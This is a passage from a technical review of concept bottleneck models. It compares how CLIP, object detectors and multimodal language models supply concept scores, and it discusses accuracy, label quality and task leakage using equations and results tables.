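Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a bottleneck to a network that someone has already trained. For each concept, they collect 50 pairs of images with and without it and pass them through the backbone. A linear support vector machine then finds a flat boundary between the two groups of feature vectors. The vector d_j perpendicular to this boundary is the concept direction, and the score of a new image with features z is

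c_j = (z · d_j) / ‖d_j‖²

The example images can come from a different dataset. Other ways to find a direction include subtracting the mean features of the negative examples from those of the positive ones, as *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes.

If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the phrase vector t_j can serve as the direction, so no example images are needed. If the vectors also have length 1, the formula reduces to the dot product that LaBo uses, and the two models differ only in their phrases and heads. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took their phrases from ConceptNet, a public database of facts such as "a cat has whiskers".

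| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 88.8% | 70.1% | 61.2% |
| Post-hoc CBM, directions from examples | 77.7% | 52.0% | 58.8% |
| Post-hoc CBM, directions from text | 83.3% | 60.0% | not tested |
| Directions from examples, with residual | 87.1% | 68.0% | 61.0% |

The text version did better on both CIFAR datasets, but it also had more concepts, with 527 on CIFAR-100 compared with 170 for the version trained on examples. The last row is for the CBM with a second linear classifier, which uses the raw features to correct the CBM's class totals. This residual classifier bypasses the concepts, and most of the accuracy it recovers comes from features without names.

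Concept directions learned from annotated examples remain useful where CLIP's vocabulary is weak. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil". They classified skin lesions as benign or malignant using eight medical concepts learned from a separate, annotated dataset. The area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network.

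A direction learned on one set of images may fail on another. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) tested this with computer-generated shapes of known colour, texture and form. The team learned the directions from images that looked quite different from the task images. Concept accuracy was 98% on the first kind of image and 77% on the task images. The trained head still classified all the task images correctly. Classification accuracy fell to 21% when the team replaced it with a head that applied the true rule linking concepts to classes, so the trained head had adapted to incorrect concept scores.

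They also propose a way to predict poor transfer without concept labels for the task, which is to train a classifier to tell the features of the two datasets apart. The more easily the classifier separates them, the less the concept directions should transfer. In their synthetic tests, this measure had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual concept errors.

### A layer trained to imitate CLIP

Text directions require CLIP as the backbone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) removed this restriction with a model usually called LF-CBM. It builds on *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which uses CLIP to name the units of an existing network. LF-CBM instead starts with a name and trains a unit to fit it.

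First, GPT-3 lists important features of each class, things that often appear near it, and broader categories it belongs to. Filters remove phrases that are too long, too close to a class name, or nearly identical to another phrase. CLIP then scores every training image i for every concept j, which gives a matrix P. Meanwhile the backbone, which can be any network, turns each image into features z_i, and a new linear layer computes its own scores q_ij = w_j · z_i. Training adjusts the weights w_j so that each unit's pattern of scores across the images matches CLIP's pattern for that concept. The loss is

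L = −Σ_j (q̄_j³ · P̄_j³) / (‖q̄_j³‖ ‖P̄_j³‖)

Here q_j and P_j are the columns for concept j. The bar means the scores are shifted and rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the cube applies to each entry. Each term is the cosine similarity between the two columns after both steps.

Cubing gives the most weight to the images with the strongest scores. Suppose CLIP's rescaled scores for "crest" on five images are 2, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The first image accounts for 80% of the pattern's squared length. After cubing, the scores are 8 and four times −0.125, and the first image accounts for 99.9%. The unit must respond strongly to that image to match the pattern, while small differences among the other four hardly matter. Because the scores are rescaled, the unit learns which images score higher than others, but not what absolute score counts as "present".

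After training, the team drops every concept whose similarity on validation images is below 0.45, a threshold they chose by hand. They then fit a sparse linear head with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. The sparse standard network in the table has a similar head, but its features are unnamed.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.8% | 70.1% | 76.7% | 48.6% | 76.1% |
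| Sparse standard network | 83.0% | 58.3% | 76.0% | 38.5% | 74.4% |
| LF-CBM | 86.4% | 65.1% | 74.3% | 43.7% | 72.0% |
| Concepts in LF-CBM | 128 | 824 | 211 | 2,202 | 4,505 |

Places365 is a set of scene images, and ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. LF-CBM was the first CBM scaled to ImageNet. On CUB, LF-CBM's backbone had already learned to classify the same 200 bird species, so its features separated the species before the concept layer was added.

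The 0.45 filter checks whether a unit agrees with CLIP, not whether the concept is in the image. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the difference on their synthetic shapes. An LF-CBM trained on true concept labels, with 25% of them flipped at random, had a concept accuracy of 98%. Another, trained on CLIP's scores, had a concept accuracy of 56%, but its learned head still classified 99% of the images correctly.

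The two results differ because of the kind of error in the labels. Let c̃ be the labels used for training, c* the true concepts and z the features. At the weights that fit c̃ best, the gradient of the true loss is proportional to

E[(c̃ − c*) ⊗ z]

where ⊗ multiplies every label error by every feature. Random errors have no relation to the features, so their products average to zero and the fitted weights are also right for the true concepts. If CLIP scores "boat" highly whenever it detects water, the errors rise and fall with the water features, and the unit learns to detect water. The synthetic shapes are unlike most of the photographs that CLIP was trained on, so its labels may be better on ordinary images.

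### Sparse decomposition

All of these readouts score each concept separately, so a concept that is absent from an image can score high only because its phrase has a vector similar to that of a concept that is present. Suppose the concepts are "long beak", with the vector a = (1, 0), and "curved beak", with b = (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.8. A photograph of a bird with a long, straight beak has the vector v = (0.9992, 0.04). Direct similarity gives 1.00 for "long beak" and 0.82 for "curved beak", even though the beak is straight.

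Sparse decomposition instead looks for a short list of concepts whose vectors add up to the image's vector. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, state the problem as

minimise ‖w‖₀ subject to w ≥ 0 and cos(v, Tw) ≥ 1 − ε

The columns of T are the phrase vectors, w holds the concept scores, and ‖w‖₀ is the number of nonzero scores. In the example, "long beak" has a cosine similarity of 0.9992 with the image, so one concept is enough for ε = 0.01.

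Searching through all combinations is impractical for a large vocabulary. SpLiCE therefore solves an easier problem, in which a penalty on the sum of the scores replaces the count:

minimise ‖Tw − v‖² + 2λ Σ_j w_j subject to w ≥ 0

With λ = 0.2, the penalty lowers the bird's score for "long beak" to 0.80 and its score for "curved beak" to exactly 0. "Curved beak" would receive a positive score alongside "long beak" only if its similarity exceeded 0.8 times that of "long beak" by more than λ(1 − 0.8) = 0.04. Here the difference is only 0.024.

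The zero score for "curved beak" means that the concept adds too little to the explanation once "long beak" is included, not that the beak is straight. If CLIP's vector only faintly reflected a real curve, the method would drop a correct concept. Unlike direct similarity scores, these scores also depend on the rest of the vocabulary, so adding "long straight beak" could lower the score for "long beak" for the same photograph.

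Bhalla and colleagues built a general vocabulary of 10,000 single words and 5,000 two-word phrases from the captions of a large web dataset. Because CLIP's image vectors and text vectors lie in different regions of the space, they subtracted the average image vector from each image vector and the average phrase vector from each phrase vector, then rescaled the results to length 1. They required nonnegative scores because the opposite of a concept such as "tiger" has no clear meaning. When they allowed negative scores, the weighted sum of concept vectors came slightly closer to the image vector, but the concepts matched human captions less well.

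The method assumes that CLIP's vector for a combination of things is roughly the sum of its vectors for each thing. To test this, the team combined two images into one picture and approximated its vector as a weighted sum of the two originals. On ImageNet, the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to the 0.5 each of a plain average. The cosine similarity between the weighted sum and the picture's actual vector was 0.76, so addition captured much but not all of the combined picture.

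SpLiCE is mainly a tool for describing images and datasets, usually with five to 20 concepts per image. In CIFAR-100, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", and the team found such clothing in at least 70 of the class's 600 photographs. The summed vector can also replace the original for classification, and it kept much of CLIP's accuracy, although its cosine similarity to the original was often no better than that of a sum of random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the mismatch to meaningless content in CLIP's vectors. But some of the missing content matters, because accuracy on ImageNet rose considerably when they added the class names, many of them animal species, to the vocabulary.

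The same limit appears with bird species. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) compared several concept methods in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, dividing the CUB species into training and held-out groups. SpLiCE, which does not train on either group, correctly identified 10.0% of the birds in the training group and 5.3% in the held-out group. CLIP itself identified 46.8% and 48.1%.

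Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, apply sparse decomposition to a vocabulary made for each task. Their model, PCBM-ReD, finds the scores with orthogonal matching pursuit. This algorithm picks the phrase that best matches the image vector, subtracts its contribution, and picks the phrase that best matches what is left. After each pick it recalculates the scores of all the chosen phrases, and it stops after n of them. The stated problem does not require positive scores. Gong and colleagues discard the remainder and give the head only the rebuilt vector, so for a class with weight vector u the total is

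u · Σ_j w_j t_j + bias = Σ_j w_j (u · t_j) + bias

The concept scores are w_j and the class weights are u · t_j. The head's weights can't vary freely across concepts, because phrases with similar vectors must have similar weights.

PCBM-ReD averaged 87.0% accuracy over the same 11 datasets, compared with 85.7% for LaBo and 87.4% for the linear probe. On CUB it reached 84.8%, slightly above the probe's 84.5%. In a test on three datasets, its accuracy nearly levelled off at 300 concepts. Replacing the decomposition with CLIP's similarity scores lowered accuracy significantly.

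If u is CLIP's text vector for a class name, the model can also classify without training images for the task. Its accuracy then averaged 69.73%, compared with 69.69% for CLIP itself. The rebuilt vectors therefore keep nearly everything that CLIP uses to separate the classes. But this tests the sum of the concept vectors, which can be accurate even if some of the concepts are not in the image.

### Separate concept layers for images and text

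An ordinary CBM has a fixed head, so it can predict only the classes it was trained on. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the head with a second concept layer that scores text. One layer turns CLIP's image vector into scores for a list of concepts, and the other turns CLIP's text vector into scores for the same list. The model then compares the photograph's concept scores with those of a class name such as "northern cardinal".

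An object detector supplies yes-or-no labels for training the image layer. For the text layer, the targets are similarities between the class name or caption and each concept, which a separate language model computes, and the loss is the cubed cosine from LF-CBM. A further loss trains both layers to match images with their correct classes. At test time, the model sets negative scores to zero and computes

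match(x, y) = e^τ · Σ_{top n} (a_j b_j) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the concept scores of image x and text y, and τ is a learned constant. The sum covers only the n concepts with the largest products.

To add a class, a user types its name, and the text layer produces concept scores that replace the head weights. For image search, the model ranks images by how well they match a typed query. For the query "Give me a crane", the concept "cranes" had a normalised score of 0.340 for the top image and 0.138 for the text, so it contributed 0.047 to the match. The image showed a machine, and "construction site" contributed 0.019. The query "crane, the animal" returned an image of a bird, though "lobster" made the third-largest contribution to the match.

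Shi and colleagues first compared the model with four other CBMs on classes it had trained on, with five concepts per class (NEC = 5) and the same CLIP backbone:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM4CV | 53.7% | 14.6% | 3.6% | 3.8% | 18.9% |
| LaBo | 78.7% | 44.8% | 42.0% | 24.3% | 47.4% |
| LF-CBM | 84.1% | 56.5% | 31.4% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% | 65.7% | 60.4% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
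| Multimodal CBM | 88.7% | 66.3% | 58.8% | 70.5% | 71.1% |

The average improvement of 23.28 percentage points reported in the abstract is the gain over the mean of the four older models, which LM4CV's low results pull down. The gain over VLG-CBM, the best of the four, is 2.48 points and comes almost entirely from ImageNet.

Shi and colleagues tested unseen classes by training the model once on 12 million captioned web images, using SpLiCE's 15,000 concepts, and applying it to seven datasets without further training. In this test the match included all the nonnegative concept scores, so the explanations were no longer limited to five concepts. Accuracy averaged 69.2%, compared with 79.1% for CLIP. The gap was about one percentage point on CIFAR-10, nine on ImageNet and 26 on CUB (36.3% versus 62.3%). They suspect that the general vocabulary lacks the attributes that distinguish bird species.

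Accuracy fell less in image retrieval. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the correct image ranked first for 61.8% of the captions, compared with 64.9% for CLIP. In the reverse task, a correct caption ranked first for 71.7% of the images, compared with 85.3% for CLIP. The team also found more errors for abstract queries and attributed them to the object detector, whose labels are skewed towards concrete things.

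In a test of interventions, raising the scores of concepts labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB. When the labels were shuffled between concepts, accuracy fell to 81.1% and 53.5%, so the gain depended on which concepts were raised. However, the detector used to make the training labels checked only for concepts listed for the image's true class. If the test images were labelled in the same way, the corrections also revealed the class, and the gains overstate what a user could achieve by checking attributes.

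Ozdemir and colleagues get closer to CLIP's accuracy on unseen classes with a single matrix A that converts both image and text vectors into concept scores. The match between image v and class text t is

(vA) · (tA) = v A Aᵀ t

The columns of A start as phrase vectors. During training, one loss keeps them close to those phrases, and another keeps the model's predictions close to CLIP's. Accuracy on CUB was 45.7% for species seen in training and 47.3% for unseen species, each about one point below CLIP's. With thousands of concepts, A Aᵀ can approach a multiple of the identity matrix, and the formula then reproduces CLIP's ranking regardless of which concepts the columns are named after. The team's results also suggest this risk, since giving more weight to CLIP's predictions generally improved accuracy, but very high weights brought unrelated concepts into the explanations.

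### Does the score follow the attribute or the class?

Every readout based on CLIP assumes that the score for "tail" is higher when a tail is visible. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this assumption with three groups of images. The first group showed a class together with a concept that belongs to it, for example foxes with visible tails. The second showed the same class without the concept, such as foxes whose tails are hidden or outside the frame. The third showed another class that lacks the concept. The team repeated the random sampling ten times for each combination of classes and concept and compared the average CLIP scores:

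| Dataset | Same class, concept visible | Same class, concept not visible | Other class, concept absent | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (buildings) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

The failure rate is the share of comparisons in which the group without the concept had the higher average score. On CUB, it was about half, as expected from a score with no information about whether the concept is visible. Changing the class lowered the score by 1.4 to 4.5 points, while hiding the concept changed it by less than 0.2 points. CLIP's score for a bird part therefore depended mainly on the kind of object in the image.

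This explains how a CBM can have high accuracy but poor concepts. If "tail" scores highly for every fox, that score helps the head recognise foxes even when no tail is visible. The test covers parts of objects and architectural elements, so it does not measure how well CLIP detects colours or textures. A sparse decomposition starts from the same image vector and cannot recover a distinction that the vector does not contain.

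Kazmierczak and colleagues propose a repair called CHILI, which looks inside CLIP's image encoder. The encoder divides an image into patches, and in each layer several attention heads (a different use of "head" from the classifier at the end of a CBM) collect information from them. Because the encoder adds these pieces together, the concept score splits into

S = Σ_{l,h,i} A_{i,l,h} + ε

where A_{i,l,h} is the contribution of patch i through attention head h in layer l, and ε is a remainder. CHILI first filters out isolated patches with extreme values, which tend to store information about the whole image. It then weights the attention heads and layers to separate contributions from the concept itself from those of its surroundings, and keeps only the first part as the concept score. For a fox with a hidden tail, the body might suggest a tail, but that evidence would count as context. The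 team reports that CHILI outlines concepts in images better than competing methods and also detects them better in misleading contexts, with a limited loss of accuracy when a CBM uses its scores.

A second repair learns where to look. Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, give each concept j a trainable query vector q_j. The model compares this query with the features of every patch and of the whole image, and turns the results into attention weights that sum to 1:

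α_j = softmax(K q_j / √d), e_j = Vᵀ α_j

K and V are two learned transformations of the image features, and d is the length of the query. The vector e_j summarizes the image for one concept, and the concept score is the cosine similarity between e_j and the phrase vector t_j. The query for "crest" can therefore give most weight to patches at the top of the head, while the query for "tail" uses other patches.

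For training, Zhong and colleagues combine the label loss with a contrastive loss, which raises the scores of positive concepts relative to negative ones:

L = −log [ Σ_pos exp(s_j/τ) / (Σ_pos exp(s_j/τ) + Σ_neg exp(s_j/τ)) ]

They report higher accuracy than earlier CBMs and than a linear probe on CLIP. However, the loss treats all concepts associated with an image's class as positive, whether or not they are visible. A fox with a hidden tail still counts as a positive example for "tail", so this loss rewards the error that Kazmierczak and colleagues measured. Attention lets the model use the right patch, but the model can also fit these labels using other patches.

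*CHOQOLATE* (Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel, 2026) groups related concepts that CLIP confuses, rather than trying to separate them. In a dataset of cats, dogs and cars, the scores for "hair", "muzzle" and "tail" rose and fell together, and "tail" was active even for close-ups of cats' faces. The model combines such concepts into a few nodes, using weighted sums of individual scores and of the minimum and maximum of each pair. A user then reads one node as a cluster of animal features instead of relying on a separate "tail" score. This grouping loses detail. With eight nodes for the 200 species of CUB, *CHOQOLATE* reached 34.2% accuracy, while the best competing method with the same number of nodes reached 35.8%.

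## How are concept scores obtained from object detectors and generative multimodal models?

CLIP's score for "tail" depends more on the kind of animal in a photograph than on whether its tail is visible. An object detector has to mark where a phrase applies in the image, and a multimodal language model can answer a direct question about the tail. Many systems use such a model only to label training images and then train a small concept layer on the labels. Others call the large model again for every new image.

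### Labels from an object detector

VLG-CBM takes its labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that accepts any phrase and returns boxes around the matching parts of an image, each with a confidence value. Srivastava and colleagues first ask a language model for the visual features of each class, as LF-CBM does. For a photograph of class y, they prompt the detector with the phrases listed for that class and keep the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold T. The label of concept j for image i is then

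o_ij = 1 if at least one box for concept j remains, and 0 otherwise

The method removes any concept that has no box in any training image. This is meant to exclude concepts that a photograph can't show, such as "loud music", which LF-CBM had used. A concept layer on top of the backbone learns to predict the concept labels, with a separate binary loss for each concept, and a sparse linear head learns to predict the class from the standardised concept scores. The concept layer scores new images without the detector.

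The boxes also supply extra training images. The team crops a photograph to a randomly chosen box and changes its label vector to mark only that box's concept as present. A crop around a cardinal's crest trains the layer on the crest without the rest of the bird, but the label is wrong for any other concept visible in the crop, such as red feathers. These crops are the only part of training that ties a score to its box, because the layer otherwise receives features of the whole image and a yes-or-no label for each concept.

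De Santis and colleagues object that labels made this way depend on the class and therefore cause leakage. Suppose the language model lists "red breast" for the cardinal but not for the summer tanager. The detector never searches tanager photographs for a red breast, so they are all labelled 0, although the birds' breasts are red. To fit this label, the concept layer has to separate cardinals from tanagers. If the language model listed the phrase only for cardinals and the detector found a red breast in every cardinal photograph, the concept label would be identical to the class label. High accuracy would not expose the problem, since Srivastava and colleagues prove that even a random concept layer supports accurate classification if it is wide enough. Prompting the detector with every phrase for every image would remove the dependence on the class, but it takes more calls and could produce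 more false boxes.

### Asking whether a concept is present

When a multimodal language model answers a question such as "Does this bird have a crest?", its sampled reply makes a crude score, because it is only yes or no and may change when someone repeats the question. Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, avoid both problems for text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The team reads these probabilities at the first position of the reply. The score of concept j for input x is

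c_j(x) = Σ_{w ∈ Y} P(w | prompt for x and j)

where Y is the set of tokens that mean yes. For the model Llama 3.1, Y has 13 members, which differ in capital letters, leading spaces and punctuation and include the German "ja".

Suppose a team prompts a model to judge whether the adjective "sarcastic" describes a comment, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.48, " yes" 0.12, "YES" 0.01 and "No" 0.29. The remaining 0.10 belongs to other openings, such as "The". The score is 0.48 + 0.12 + 0.01 = 0.61, and it stays the same however often the team runs the prompt. The formula counts the 0.10 as a no, even though a reply that begins "The adjective fits" would be positive. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues drop this remainder because they take the true probability to be proportional to the sum. That holds only if the remainder is proportional too, which may not be true for every adjective. Dividing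 by the total for yes and no would give 0.61 / 0.90, or about 0.68.

The concepts in Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues' model are adjectives that social scientists chose for describing hate speech and replies to it. A gate reduces the scores of adjectives that matter less for the text, and a small network with one hidden layer then maps the scores to labels. The method averaged an F1 score of 0.69 across five datasets and beat the most recently published results on four of them. Adding features from an ordinary text network improved results by another 1.8% on average, but those features bypass the concepts.

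The formula would also work for images if the prompt contained a photograph instead of a comment, but the image systems described here keep only the hard yes-or-no answer. Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, asked the multimodal model LLaVA-Phi3 about every concept in every training image and trained a CBM on the answers. De Santis and colleagues, who mainly use a multimodal model to label features found inside a network, also tested its labels on the attributes in CUB. They gave GPT-4.1 a grid of 25 photographs and a second grid of 25 positive examples, and asked which photographs in the first grid showed a given attribute. Its answers agreed with the crowdworkers' labels 69.5% of the time, compared with 65.9% without the second grid. Some of the disagreements may be the crowdworkers' mistakes. Agreement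 rose to 74.0% when the model received one photograph per call, but this would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250.

First-token scores can fail without any visible sign. Frontera Del Valle (2026), in *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision–Language Models*, describes a small model, SmolVLM-2B, that seemed to name colours little better than chance. The model was answering "Green" with a leading space and a capital letter, but the scoring program looked up the probability of "green". The program now checks which form each model produces, and reports no score if the listed answers have a combined probability below 0.5. Where a model allowed both methods, first-token scores and parsed replies agreed on 97% to 100% of trials. The interfaces to Gemini and GPT-4o offered no usable first-token probabilities. First-token scores are also harder to use with models that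 reason before answering, because the first token is part of the reasoning.

### Does the form of the answer matter?

Frontera Del Valle also tested whether a model's accuracy depends on how a question describes the possible answers. Each question named an object in one of 200 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and offered nine positions, the cells of a 3 × 3 grid, so chance accuracy was 11.1%. One version described the cells with phrases such as "top-left", another with pixel coordinates, and a third with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 999. The model always replied with the number of an option, so only the descriptions changed between versions.

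| Model | Phrases | Pixel coordinates | Coordinates from 0 to 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 68.5% | 20.0% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 46.0% | 13.5% | 19.0% |

Qwen3-VL-4B located the object in most photographs when the answer options were phrases, so its 20.0% accuracy with pixel coordinates doesn't measure what it can detect. When the coordinates were in the question ("what object is at this position?"), using pixel coordinates reduced its accuracy only from 96.0% to 92.5%. The two Qwen models tie on phrases, but each far outperforms the other on the kind of coordinates its developers report using in training. Gemini reached 94.5% with phrases and lost 11.1 points with pixel coordinates, counting only the replies that could be parsed. GPT-4o showed no significant loss.

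A low concept score from a prompted readout may therefore come from the prompt rather than the image features. Rewording the question is an easy way to check for this, and asking for concepts in ordinary words is safer than asking for numerical measurements or positions. The experiment did not vary the wording of yes-or-no questions, so it does not show how much rewording would change those scores.

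A concept such as "red breast" may have different boundaries in different models, even when each model applies its own boundary consistently. Frontera Del Valle asked five models to name the colours on a wheel and kept the names that each model used consistently. The five lists all differed, and green was the only colour in the same place on every list. Qwen3-VL-4B's list had no "red" because the model named the wheel's reddest colour "pink".

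### Written descriptions and relations

A single request can cover many concepts if the model describes the image in free text. *Simulating Concept Bottlenecks with Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents LangCBM, which describes the visual concepts in an image in text. A lightweight second stage extracts the concepts from the text and predicts the label. Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on example outputs and may continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. On synthetic and real images, LangCBM's concept and label accuracy were competitive with other CBMs, and its accuracy after interventions was high.

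If a model's free description of a cardinal doesn't mention a crest, the bird may have no crest or the model may have left it out. Asking about each concept directly avoids this ambiguity, and fine-tuning the model to cover the same concepts in every description can reduce it.

A description can also express how things relate. Separate scores for "cat" and "branch" do not record whether the cat is standing on the branch. Yamaguchi and Nishida (2026), in *Relational Bottleneck Models*, have a multimodal model write up to five triplets of subject, predicate and object, such as (cat, stands on, branch), each with an importance between 0 and 1. The same model then answers the question from the triplets without the image. It computes a separate probability for the next word from each triplet r_k and combines them as

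p(word) ∝ Π_k p(word | r_k, question, answer so far)^{s_k}

where the weights s_k come from the importance values and sum to 1. Suppose two triplets have equal weight, the first gives "pancake" 0.9 and "waffle" 0.1, and the second gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The products are √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.60 and √(0.1 × 0.6) = 0.24, so "pancake" wins with about 71%.

The method needs no training. Yamaguchi and Nishida also built a baseline that writes up to ten single concepts instead of triplets and also answers without the image. Triplets did better than this baseline in 15 of 18 comparisons across three multimodal models and six benchmarks. On GQA, a set of questions about photographs, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.0% with triplets, 46.7% with single concepts and 60.7% when it answered directly from the image. The answers depend heavily on the triplets, since replacing them with irrelevant ones reduced accuracy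 to 12.4%. In the same test, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which keeps the image available, fell only from 52.0% to 26.1%.

But the model is given the question before it writes the triplets, so a triplet can contain the answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is what food is on a plate, and one triplet is (pancake, is on, plate). A user can check this triplet against the photograph, but it does not explain how the model recognised the pancake. In a CBM for birds, the equivalent would be a concept that names the species.

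The evidence for the combination rule is also weak. The formula limits each weight to at most about 2.7 times any other, yet accuracy on 100 validation questions fell from 53% to 38% when the weights were equal. Such a large effect from such similar weights needs to be tested on more questions. Putting all the triplets into one prompt, still without the image, raised accuracy to 59%.

### Reading words from intermediate layers

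The readouts so far use what the model writes or is about to write. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, read words from the layers in between. Their method starts with a vector h from layer ℓ, which may belong to one patch of the image or to the last position before the answer. A matrix J_ℓ estimates how a small change in that layer affects the final layer, averaged over many example questions. The score of a vocabulary word w is

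score(w | h) = u_w · Norm(J_ℓ h)

where Norm is the model's own final rescaling step and u_w is the vector that the model uses to compute the score of w as its next token. If "bicycle" ranks near the top for a patch, the concept is readable there. For image patches the same uninformative words tended to come first whatever the picture, so the team subtracts the average vector of a set of ordinary photographs before reading.

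This readout scores the whole vocabulary at once and can show where in the image a concept appears. It works best for single-token concepts. "Bicycle" is one token for Qwen3-VL when preceded by a space and two otherwise, and a phrase such as "striped wing" takes several tokens. Huang and Wang therefore also represent a concept by a set of related tokens.

The model still computes its answer from the complete vectors, whether or not anyone reads the words, so the readout does not make it a CBM. Huang and Wang could redirect the model's answers by changing the parts of the vectors associated with particular concepts, so the model does use some of the information they read. But other information can still affect the answer without appearing in the list of words. To prevent this, a designer would have to pass only the word scores to a prediction head.

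### Inputs that combine image and text

A concept such as "athletic performance" may appear in a news item's photograph or its text. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) concatenate CLIP's image and text vectors and compute one set of concept scores from them. A language model proposes the concepts. Each concept's training target is the sum of its similarity to the image, measured by CLIP, and its similarity to the text, measured by a separate sentence model. A high sum can come from the photograph, the text or both, so the explanation doesn't show which of them supports the concept.

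Their model, f-CBM, differs from an ordinary joint CBM in two ways. Its head gives each concept a learned curve for each class, so a contribution can level off as the score rises. The training loss also includes a penalty for task leakage,

[(I(ĉ_j; y) − I(c_j; y)) / H(y)]²

where ĉ_j is the predicted score, c_j is its target, and H(y) is the uncertainty of the label. The table gives results with the smaller of two CLIP backbones. CT-CBM selects a subset of the concepts and has a side channel during training that the team removes afterwards.

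| Model | News accuracy | News task leakage | CUB accuracy | CUB task leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CLIP without concepts | 98.5% | | 91.3% | |
| Independent CBM | 97.3% | 0.027 | 66.2% | 0.032 |
| LF-CBM, extended to text | 98.1% | 0.388 | 69.8% | 0.063 |
| CT-CBM | 98.3% | 0.377 | 70.2% | 0.029 |
| f-CBM | 97.7% | 0.005 | 79.3% | 0.026 |

The news task has only four categories (sports, music, food and technology) and 195 concepts, so the models differ little in accuracy. They differ far more in leakage. When Moreau and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their target values on this task, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy improved consistently, and CT-CBM became less accurate.

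The bird task covers 15 species. CUB has no captions, so descriptions of each bird were generated from its annotated attributes. The text input therefore already states many of the concepts, yet f-CBM was still 12 points less accurate than CLIP without concepts. In both tasks the concept targets are similarity scores, which may not match what the image shows, so a low concept error means only that the predictions agree with those scores.

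### How good are the labels from foundation models?

Debole and colleagues compared labels from CLIP, Grounding DINO and LLaVA-Phi3 with human or exact labels on CUB, CelebA and Shapes3d, a set of computer-generated scenes with coloured objects. Each cell gives precision, the share of assigned labels that are correct, followed by recall, the share of true cases that the model found. Both are averages over all concepts.

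| Source of labels | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

No source was best on every dataset. Debole and colleagues suspect that the rendered scenes in Shapes3d are too unlike the models' training images, since colours and simple shapes should be easy concepts. Grounding DINO's result on CUB looks excellent, but it may depend heavily on the prompts. If the detector was prompted only with the attributes of each bird's own species, as in the original VLG-CBM, every "present" label would be correct by construction, because CUB's concept labels also describe the species. LLaVA-Phi3 is small by current standards, and larger models might label better but would need more compute.

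They also measured leakage in CBMs trained on these labels. They ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the class, then trained pairs of linear classifiers on the first concept, the first two, and so on, with one classifier in each pair using predicted scores and the other using true values. The leakage measure is the average advantage of the classifiers that use predicted scores, scaled so that 1 is the maximum. On CelebA, where the task is to predict gender from 39 other attributes, leakage was 0.99 for the CBM trained on LLaVA's answers, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.41 for a CBM with human labels. On CUB it was 0.10 or less for every model, but this is weaker evidence that the concepts are free of leakage than it seems, because CUB's true concepts already identify the species and predicted scores can add little. The measure also tends to be low for any model that classifies badly.

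### What a few human labels add

A small number of human labels can correct much of this. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, label 340 training images by hand and spread those labels to other images with a Gaussian process. This statistical method predicts a value for a new point from its similarity to labelled points, and it also estimates its own uncertainty. The similarity between two images with feature vectors z_a and z_b is

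k(z_a, z_b) = α² exp(−‖z_a − z_b‖² / 2ρ²)

where α and ρ are fitted to the data. At a distance of ρ the similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3ρ it is about 1%. An image far from every labelled example therefore receives an uncertain score, and the system can ask a person about the concepts it is least sure of. The features come from CLIP or from DINO, an image network trained without text (and not the detector Grounding DINO). The team calls the model VH-CBM.

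The table gives the F1 score for concepts, then the F1 score for class labels. In the skin-lesion task, the concepts are seven lesion types and the label is benign or malignant.

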